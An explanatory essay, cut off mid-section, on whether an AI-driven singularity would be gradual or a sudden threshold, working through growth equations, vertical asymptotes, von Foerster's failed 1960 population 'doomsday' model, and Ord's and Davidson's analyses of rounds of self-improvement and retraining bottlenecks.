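# Is the Singularity a Gradual Approach or a Sudden Threshold, and Is the Last Step the Hardest?

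## What is meant by a singularity, an asymptote and a threshold

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines that can improve machines drive change too fast or too deep for people to predict. Futurists borrowed the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0. The technological sense does not require the mathematical one, though the two are easy to confuse. A person can expect machines to transform human life within a decade and still deny that any quantity will become infinite.

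The main question is whether machine-driven progress would slow down as it nears some limit, keep speeding up smoothly, or pass a point after which different rules apply. A related question is whether the last stretch is the hardest, which involves several distinct claims.

### Where the word comes from

The usual starting point is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalls a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about the acceleration of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam reported this in a single sentence after von Neumann's death. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it is unclear whether either man had a particular curve in mind. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles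 to no limit, not even an infinite one, so the term is a fair image of losing one's bearings but a poor description of a graph that shoots upwards.

Machines enter with the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. (Most of the paper is about memory and meaning in the brain, since Good thought that a designer would first have to understand more about human brains or human thought.)

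An intelligence explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, and on how long each takes to build. The argument that a machine can design a better one doesn't establish either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later analyzed the explosion in terms of growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the return from using intelligence to make more intelligence.

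The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw superhuman intelligence as its essence; without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches. He argued by analogy that models would fail. Animals adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection, while people can run through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would follow.

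Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware trends would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work behind them, leaving people with very powerful computers but no further progress.

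The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for something closer to a trend. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a future period, not a point, in which rapid technological change transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected growth to become steep enough to look vertical before the middle of this century, but he wrote that the growth rates would remain mathematically finite. He held that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This is a stronger claim than the plain exponential growth that readers often remember him for.

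Good described a mechanism, Vinge a limit on foresight, and Kurzweil an accelerating trend. It is possible to accept one of these ideas and reject the others. The word "singularity" still has more than one meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines it as infinite growth in finite time and also as the theoretical endpoint of a runaway in AI progress. The survey notes that people commonly apply the word to very rapid progress even when the underlying growth contains no mathematical singularity.

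### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of mental work. Genewein and colleagues define that level as the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Since existing systems already outdo people in many respects, the first system to reach that level would be superhuman at much of what it did.

Superintelligence means general ability far above the human level. A program that plays the board game Go better than anyone does not count, because it excels in only one domain. By Genewein and colleagues' standard, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually any task, even if the experts worked on that one task for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

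Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its length depends partly on where one sets the start and end. The same events count as a shorter takeoff if the end is when AI becomes better than any single expert, rather than better than an entire research field. Neither endpoint is a natural boundary, and Genewein and colleagues treat both as rough markers on a continuum of intelligence.

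Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term for the whole range of cases, from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. On this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems help to write the code for new ones. But we can infer little from this about whether an intelligence explosion will follow, because the definition also includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

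### Two kinds of asymptote and five shapes of progress

An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. In ordinary speech, an "asymptotic" approach is usually a slow one, which fits a horizontal asymptote, or ceiling. Suppose a system starts with a score of 0 out of 100 and closes half the remaining distance each year. It scores 50, then 75, then 87.5, and never reaches 100.

On a graph of capability over time, a vertical asymptote marks a date rather than a level. Suppose a system's capability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. If the pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit within two years, and capability would exceed any finite level before the two years were up. This example uses the same sequence of halvings as the previous one, but applies it to the waiting times instead of the gains, so capability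 grows without limit instead of approaching a ceiling. A person who calls progress "asymptotic" could therefore mean either that it will nearly stop or that it will accelerate without limit.

Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. He treats the vertical asymptote as a sign that some process missing from the model must take over before the date of the asymptote. Such a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth before then.

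Between and around the two asymptotes there are five shapes to keep apart.

Growth **levels off** when the gains shrink and the curve approaches a ceiling. This kind of growth often looks exponential at first, in which case the whole curve is shaped like a stretched S.

Under **exponential growth**, the measure rises by the same percentage in every period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 and rounding down. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but the curve would still be finite at every date.

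In **super-exponential growth without a vertical asymptote**, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure eventually overtakes every exponential, but it remains finite on every date. Kurzweil's picture of a growth rate that itself grows exponentially is another example.

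**Growth with a vertical asymptote.** The curve accelerates fast enough to pass every finite level before a fixed date. This is the only one of the five with a mathematical singularity.

A **jump** is a single advance that puts a measure far above its past trend. Its size can conveniently be measured in years of earlier progress. If a measure has been doubling every year and one new system reaches eight times the trend value, the jump is three years.

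A single history can include several of these shapes. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would be exponential at a rate set by human researchers, become super-exponential as AI took over the research, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and then flatten as it approached a ceiling. Whether such a history is gradual or explosive depends on which part of it is being described.

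### What counts as a threshold

People who call the singularity a threshold may mean a jump in ability, as defined above, in which one system is poor at some kind of work and its successor is very good at it.

They can also mean a point in the feedback between AI and AI research. Each improvement makes the systems better at research, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Above the feedback threshold, each round of self-improvement makes the next proportional gain come faster, while below it the gains slow down even though AI still contributes.

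Crossing the feedback threshold need not involve any jump. Suppose an imaginary laboratory's software doubles in efficiency in twelve months. If ideas get harder to find slightly faster than its AI systems get better at finding them, each doubling might take 5% longer than the one before, and the tenth would take almost nineteen months. If the systems were somewhat better at research, each doubling might instead take 5% *less* time than the one before. The tenth would then take under eight months, and if the pattern never broke, the endless series of doublings would fit inside twenty years. The improvement in the systems changes a slowing curve into one with a vertical asymptote. An observer at the time would have trouble noticing the change, because the second doubling takes 12.6 months in the first case and 11.4 in the second, and no single advance marks the crossing.

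A jump can also happen without self-sustaining feedback. One clever method could put a laboratory three years ahead of its trend, after which progress would resume at the old pace.

Vinge's threshold is the point past which people cannot predict, so it concerns the forecaster as much as the machines. Kurzweil tells a parable about a man who guards a lake against lily pads, which double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1% of the water, he thinks it safe to go on holiday. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The pads' doubling time never changed, but the man was surprised because he had not calculated how soon they would cover the lake.

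Vinge worried that the important decisions would come from minds that human models cannot represent, and plotting the trend more carefully would not solve that problem. It is uncertain how much this would limit prediction. A person who cannot predict a chess champion's next move can still predict who will win, and some broad features of a world with superintelligence might be predictable in the same way. The threshold also depends on the observer. Kurzweil said history would appear to rupture only to people without technological enhancement.

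There could be more than one such point. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may bring a series of large changes as it speeds up work across science and technology, rather than a single transformative step when AGI arrives. Forecasts could then fail in one field while still holding in another.

### Whether the final step is the hardest

The saying that the final step is the hardest covers at least four claims:

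- Near a ceiling, the same effort brings smaller and smaller gains.
- The last tasks that machines have not taken over resist automation longer than the others did, and can hold back everything that depends on them.
- The last errors in a system's work cost far more to remove than the first ones.
- The last part of AI research that people still do is the hardest part to hand over to machines.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A system could be far below any ceiling on intelligence and still make rare mistakes that nobody knows how to prevent. It could also be extremely reliable at every task it has learned yet unable to choose a good research question.

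Progress would also follow a different curve under each claim. A ceiling slows progress permanently, while a human task that is hard to automate slows it only until somebody automates that task. Genewein and colleagues expect the pressure to do so to rise as the tasks left to people become economic bottlenecks. If everything else already runs at machine speed by then, removing the last obstacle could cause a burst of progress. The hardest step would then come just before the fastest progress, so a long period of slow progress would be poor evidence that later progress will also be slow.

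## When accelerating growth runs to infinity in finite time

The simplest equation with a vertical asymptote makes the speed of progress depend only on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of capability, such as the efficiency of an AI system's software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it increases. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent p determines how strongly past gains speed up new ones. When A doubles, its rate of increase doubles if p = 1, quadruples if p = 2, and rises by only about 41% if p = 0.5. Economists have long used equations like this for the growth of knowledge. Ord shows that a standard economic model of research reduces to this form when AI systems do the research and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed.

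### Finding the date of the asymptote

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than an exponential, though still without limit. If p is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises with A, and A follows a hyperbola towards a vertical asymptote.

To find the date of the asymptote, consider how long each small gain takes. At level A, a gain of dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives a finite total when p is above 1:

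A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

This expression is awkward to use because k and A₀ depend on the units of A. But the initial growth rate, g, equals kA₀^(p−1), so the total simplifies to

time to the asymptote = 1/(g(p−1))

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the same expression as an upper bound on the date. If capability always improves at least as fast as the power law requires, it becomes infinite no later than this date.

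Suppose A initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would multiply it by about 2.72 in a year if the rate stayed constant. The asymptote is then 5 years away if p = 1.2, 2 years away if p = 1.5, and 1 year away if p = 2. Halving the initial growth rate would double these times.

| p | First doubling | Each later doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
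| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 41% longer than the last | 61 years | none |
| 1 | 8.3 months | the same | 6.9 years | none |
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 13% shorter | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 29% shorter | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 6.0 months | 50% shorter | just under 1 year | 1 year |

The first doubling takes a similar time in every row, though the later paths are very different. With p = 2, most of the growth comes at the very end. A has only doubled when half the time to the asymptote has passed, and it has grown tenfold when a tenth of the time remains.

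An asymptote can also be too distant to matter. At p = 1.001, it would be 1,000 years away. After ten years, A would have grown more than 20,000-fold but would be only about 5% above the corresponding exponential.

### A test for any growth equation

There is no particular reason why the relation between capability and progress should be a power law. Ord therefore considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive from the starting level upwards. (If f reached zero at some level, A would never get past it.)

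Each small gain takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. A vertical asymptote exists exactly when that integral is finite, which for a power law means that p is above 1. Every power law that gives super-exponential growth therefore also gives an asymptote, but this isn't true of accelerating growth in general.

The standard counterexample is f(A) = A log A, with A starting above 1 so that the logarithm is positive. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit. To solve the equation, let u = log A. The rate of change of u is the percentage growth rate of A, which is u itself, so u grows exponentially. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential:

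A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from A = 10, with time in years, A grows to about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it is still finite on every date.

The doubling times make it clearer why there is no asymptote. If A starts at 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41, the third 0.29, and the nth roughly 1/n. These times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. A thousand doublings take about 7 years and a million take about 14. Under a power law with p above 1, each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

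A slightly faster-growing function is enough to bring back the asymptote. With f(A) = A(log A)², for example, the integral is finite. Ord describes a family of functions that fall just short of producing an asymptote. The first is A log A, which gives a double exponential, the next is A log A log(log A), which gives a triple exponential, and so on. Raising the last factor in any of these functions to a power above 1 produces an asymptote.

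An asymptote also doesn't guarantee dramatic growth long before its date. If dA/dt = e^A, with t in years and A starting at zero, the asymptote is exactly one year away, but A is still below 14 thirty seconds before it. A model with an asymptote could therefore break down before A gets very high.

Jafari and colleagues also use the integral as a design rule for safety. If an operator limits improvement so that the integral stays infinite, for example by capping electrical power, the model does not reach infinity in finite time. Growth could still be fast, because a growth rate of A log A also satisfies the rule.

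### Kurzweil's preference for A log A

Ord reports that Kurzweil, who expected growth rates to stay finite, preferred A log A to powers above 1 because it avoids the vertical asymptote. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he wrote that it was "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that in an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil derives formulas that allow hyperbolic growth, then dismisses them for much the same reason.

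Kurzweil also gave a reason to expect A log A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers benefit a little from having more colleagues. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil thought the resulting double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data on technology.

A finite world rules out infinite knowledge, but it also rules out A log A as a description of growth for all time. In the example that started from 10, A would pass 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in less than four and a half years. An ordinary exponential would also eventually exceed any physical limit. The finiteness of the world therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these curves over another before limits matter, and the choice has to rest on how well each curve describes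 growth in that period.

Kurzweil's other argument could favour A log A, but only if the benefit of having more colleagues is about as large as he supposed. Ord considers the form plausible while warning that ideas becoming harder to find, or researchers duplicating each other's work, could easily push growth out of such a narrow zone. (Delays in the feedback loop make super-exponential growth without an asymptote much more common than these continuous equations suggest.)

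### The population equation that ended in 2026

Human population provides a historical test of an equation with p above 1. In most species, a larger population means more competition, so growth slows. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that a larger human population might instead raise its own growth rate, because people can communicate and cooperate.

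Von Foerster's group fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the result as a power law whose exponent, in the notation used here, is close to 2. Under this law, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the date when it would become infinite. The group's best estimate for that date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they chose Friday 13 November as the exact day.

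The exact date was partly a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. But the paper also made a serious claim about the strength of the evidence, calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

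That precision depends on the equation having the right form, and even then the date may be less certain than it seems. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests moving the asymptote to about 2100 and changing the exponent slightly, which still fits the curve reasonably well by eye.

Von Foerster's group had a curve and a loose explanation based on cooperation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism with two parts. First, technology improves faster in a larger population, because more people have more ideas and everyone can benefit from an idea once somebody has had it. The second part is the assumption, associated with Thomas Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can support. Collins (2013) explains in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative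 potential* that population growth then quickly uses up any extra income that technology provides.

In its simplest form, this mechanism makes population proportional to technology and the growth rate of technology proportional to population. The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which is the equation with p = 2. Both parts are necessary. For example, if better technology did not lead to more people, the number of people producing ideas would not rise and the feedback loop would break.

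Kremer also tested the mechanism by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that began with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for a feedback loop than a good fit to the curve of world population, because many mechanisms could produce the same curve.

The fit was fairly loose. Equitable Growth, an American economics research centre, lists Kremer's figures, which put world population at 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 1.8 billion in 1900. They imply growth of about 0.04% a year over the first thousand years and 0.8% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century. Population was about seven times larger in the later period, but its growth rate was about eighteen times higher. "Roughly proportional" is a fair description over a million years,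 but many other equations could also fit the data.

### How population left the curve

The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, shortly after von Foerster's paper appeared, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen (cited in UA.News, *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, 2026). Von Foerster's equation required the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993.

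The population itself took much longer to fall behind the curve. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the shortfall from about 1993. Willms still has population ahead of the curve in 1994, but the difference is small because the two lines were crossing at about that time. So for roughly thirty years, anyone who compared only total population with the curve would have thought the model was doing well, although growth had stopped accelerating.

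By the start of 2026 the equation gave about 205 billion people. The actual number was about 8.3 billion, by the United Nations estimate in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, which also gives the UN's forecast of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Women had about four children on average in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2. The predicted date has since passed. (UA.News calls von Foerster's model exponential, but an exponential would never have had a doomsday date.)

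### What the failure implies for later models

The failure is weak evidence that accelerating feedback is impossible. Population growth did accelerate over a very long period, and the feedback stopped for an identifiable reason. Technology continued to improve after 1960, but people stopped turning the extra income into more children, so the population of potential inventors no longer grew as the equation required.

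Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that AI might repair the broken link. If a society can buy chips that do research, wealth can produce more researchers even when families are small. The essay's opening, as given by the SSC Podcast (2019), describes this argument as "very speculative". The two cases do differ, since AI systems can be copied much faster than children grow up. But Alexander doesn't establish how much each additional AI researcher would contribute, which would determine whether p is above 1.

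The failure is more troubling for anyone who relies on a good fit. Von Foerster's group had about two thousand years of data, far more than anybody has for AI systems helping with AI research, and the acceleration still ended within a few years of publication. The equation did not include the cause, a fall in birth rates, and nobody could have predicted it from the 24 population estimates.

Population growth also left the curve early, before the steepest part began. The growth rate peaked when there were about three billion people, more than sixty years before the predicted asymptote, and the population has less than tripled since.

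Modellers of AI progress also expect their equations to fail before the asymptote. According to Ord, they claim that the equation fits a substantial stretch of the path better than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential, and explains why growth is accelerating. That stretch could be brief, but A might rise by many orders of magnitude during it.

In the table above, with an initial growth rate of 100% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost seven years if p = 1 and just under one year if p = 2. The forecast for p = 2 could be correct even if growth stopped soon afterwards, so pointing out that nothing can become infinite doesn't refute the model. A better objection would be that the thousandfold gain itself is unlikely because something will intervene first, as it did with population.

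### Why past growth cannot settle the question

Ideally, we would measure p directly by recording how fast capability improves at different levels and checking whether a 1% increase in A raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%. Jafari and colleagues propose a test of this kind that uses measurements operators already collect, including benchmark scores and power use. They hope such tests could certify when a runaway is impossible.

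Ord's integral test shows why measurements alone can't establish whether growth will reach an asymptote. The time needed to pass through any finite range of A is finite whether or not there is an asymptote. The answer depends on the rest of the integral, from the highest level yet reached up to infinity, where nobody has taken measurements. A curve whose growth rate has followed A² so far might continue to do so and reach an asymptote, switch to something like A log A and avoid one, or level off.

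Growth that follows A log A never reaches infinity in finite time, but an observer who assumed a power law would always predict that it was exactly one year from doing so. At A = 10, a 1% rise in A raises the rate of improvement by about 1.43%, so the observer would estimate p at 1.43. The estimate would fall to 1.14 at A = 1,000 and 1.07 at a million, but it would always be above 1, which the observer would take as a sign of an approaching asymptote. The growth rate g is log A and the estimate of p − 1 is 1/log A, so their product is always 1, and the estimated time remaining, 1/(g(p − 1)), is always one year.

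The opposite mistake is also possible. Measured returns could be below p = 1 over the whole observed range and then increase, perhaps because AI systems became able to do more of the research. If returns then stayed high enough, there would be an asymptote despite the earlier measurements. Jafari and colleagues' mathematical results concern inequalities that hold at every later level, and a slope from past data cannot establish that they do. Independent evidence about higher levels, such as a firm physical limit, would make the test much more informative.

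Measurement error makes the problem worse near p = 1. If growth starts at 100% a year, it reaches an asymptote after twenty years when p = 1.05, but has no asymptote when p = 0.95. The first doubling takes a little over eight months in both cases, with a difference of only about nine days. Ord points out that measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect such differences.

He still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent rises or falls as capability grows, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement.

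## Why the time each round of improvement takes matters

The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p treats self-improvement as continuous, so each gain, however small, immediately helps produce the next. Real improvements come in rounds. Human or artificial researchers devise a change, someone builds or trains the new system, and only then can that system help with further research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term epidemiologists use for the interval between one infection and the infections it causes.

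Many feedback loops have steps of this kind. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback howl builds up in steps of that length. Hardly anyone notices steps this short, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. A step in AI research can last months or years, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

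### Growth in steps

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years. A approaches infinity as time approaches exactly one year. If A instead rises by A² once at the end of each year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and reaches about 10 trillion after six years.

This is double-exponential growth, but it has no asymptote, because only finitely many rounds finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A rule that grows faster than A² would not change that.

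*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) found that asymptotes were the normal result in continuous models with increasing returns to knowledge. Asymptotes are impossible if each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without an asymptote, which looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations, is the default.

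Each round still takes a year, so A stays finite on every date, even though its doubling time falls towards zero. The short doubling times can make this easy to miss. During the sixth year of the example, A doubles more than 21 times, an average of once every 17 days.

### Ord's theorem

Rounds may get shorter as AI systems improve, so Ord lets the nth round take any time T_n and add any gain ΔA_n. He proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the times T_n add up to a finite total and the gains ΔA_n add up to infinity.

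Both conditions are necessary. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never gets past a fixed level. The conditions are also sufficient. When both hold, some finite number of rounds will carry A above any given level, and those rounds all finish before the date at which the times add up to their total, so A passes every level before that date.

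If either condition fails, the other can't make up for it. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after a year, 8 after eighteen months and 2,048 after twenty-two months. After twenty-five months it has 620 digits. A still has no asymptote, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit.

In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years while the gains add up to infinity, so there is an asymptote. But A has risen by only about 70 after fifty years, and by about 460 one year before the asymptote. Anyone living through these two histories would find the first far more alarming, although only the second has a mathematical singularity.

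Ord explains the result in terms of the steepness of a staircase, which is the height of each step divided by its length. Taller steps alone cannot make the staircase infinitely steep by a fixed date. The lengths of the steps have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

Some older forecasts relied on intervals that shrink in this way. Sandberg describes an equation by Gerald S. Hawkins, based on five data points, for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thinking. Each interval is a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many shifts would happen before about 2053. A more serious model in Sandberg's survey concerns cities, which can grow super-exponentially until they run short of resources and need an innovation to continue. Larger cities need the next innovation sooner, so this growth lasts only as long as innovations arrive faster and faster.

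### Faster computers that design faster computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a loop whose rounds might get shorter. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computing would then allow a larger artificial community, which would make the cost fall faster still.

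Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and work twice as fast each time it doubles. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Speed reaches 16 times its starting value by year 3.75. All the remaining doublings happen in the next three months, so speed becomes infinite at year 4.

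Solomonoff's own equations have no rounds of improvement, and the date at which they reach infinity depends on spending. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, that date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that budget it is about eleven years away, and with a hundredth it is more than twenty-one. Like later modellers, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He called it "a bit high", but thought growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years very likely.

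If each doubling in Ord's version must take at least three months, nothing changes for the first 3.75 years, because the fourth doubling takes exactly three months anyway. After that, every doubling takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold each year. It reaches about a thousand times its starting value after 5.25 years and a million times after 7.75. Without the three-month minimum, it would have passed both levels just before year 4.

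A minimum time per round rules out a vertical asymptote, but growth becomes exponential only if each round also multiplies speed by a constant factor. Researchers who think faster but still have to wait three months for new machines might use the extra thinking to design bigger improvements, which would keep growth faster than exponential. If improvements were also getting harder to find, the two effects could roughly cancel.

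Hans Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) examines how quickly computer speed must increase with knowledge to produce a singularity. In his first model, every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it in proportion to their own speed, the model has an asymptote, a finite time at which speed becomes infinite. Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the assumption, the asymptote remained even if speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but disappeared if speed was simply proportional to knowledge.

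The same contrast appears when progress is counted in rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years and the machines in the nth round are n times as fast as the first ones. The rounds then take 24 months, 12, 8, 6 and so on. The hundredth finishes after about ten years and the millionth after about twenty-nine. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the machines are instead n² times as fast, the rounds take 24 months, 6, 2.7, 1.5 and so on, and all of them finish within 3.3 years.

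Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then located the border more precisely. The speed of the nth machine has to grow slightly faster than n log n log(log n) and so on, the same border as in the integral test for continuous growth. The loop therefore does not need computers to improve exponentially.

The argument requires faster computers to speed up the whole round of improvement, which is doubtful. In a passage the economist Robin Hanson quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge is unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed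 up if they had sealed ones from 2018. He could not answer either question, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect that using 1998 computers would return progress to its 1998 pace.

If computing speed affects only part of the work, the time the rest takes limits how short a round can get. A two-year round that includes six months of building factory equipment will take at least six months unless someone also finds a faster way to build the equipment.

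### How short a round of AI research can get

AI development contains improvement loops of very different lengths. In Ord's example of a slow loop, it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, can take seconds.

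Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, so they may not be enough to reach the asymptote. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same would probably make some gains and then stall.

Pretraining is a more likely source of a floor, because a laboratory may have to train each new model from scratch. Tom Davidson examined this in a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumed that AI already does all AI research, and started from an estimate that software then has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. (The number could be as low as two or higher than ten.)

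If every round also includes a training run, doubling the pace of progress means halving the length of that run too. A laboratory can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software efficiency instead of five.

In the growth equation, p = 1.2 if software must double five times to double the pace of progress, and about 1.17 if it must double six times. For a given initial growth rate, the time to the asymptote is proportional to this number of doublings, so retraining, which raises it from five to six, makes the time 20% longer. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two and doubles the time to the asymptote.

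Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models. In one, better software takes effect at once, while the other uses half of the available computing power to retrain the AI continually. The table gives the number of months from full automation of AI research until the modelled software becomes infinitely efficient.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
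|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not modelled | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times longer here, far more than 20%. The 20% figure is lower because it assumes that laboratories gradually shorten training runs beforehand, as progress speeds up. The spreadsheet with the 100-day run assumes that the run is still about as long as it was in early 2025, although software is already improving some ten times faster. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if full automation arrives suddenly.

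Every entry in the table is still a time to infinity, because Forethought's models set no minimum retraining time. The 20% figure also assumes that laboratories can keep shortening a training run by spreading it over enough chips at once. Ord expects training times to reach a hard minimum, a point he makes about a similar loop in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which AI systems speed up the training of their successors.

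The minimum length of a training run matters a great deal. If each halving of the training run takes six doublings of software, getting from 100 days to 30 takes about ten doublings, a gain of just over a thousandfold. Getting down to one day takes about forty, or roughly a trillionfold. With a minimum of a month, the acceleration could end fairly early. With a minimum of a day, software might well reach a ceiling before training runs got that short.

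Producing training data is another slow step, besides training itself. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they would have no better work to learn from, so they would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

### When rounds overlap

Davidson gets his 20% figure by treating software improvement and retraining as consecutive steps, though he points out that they overlap in practice because researchers keep finding better methods while a model trains. In Ord's theorem, each round starts when the last one ends, so this overlap could seem to undermine it.

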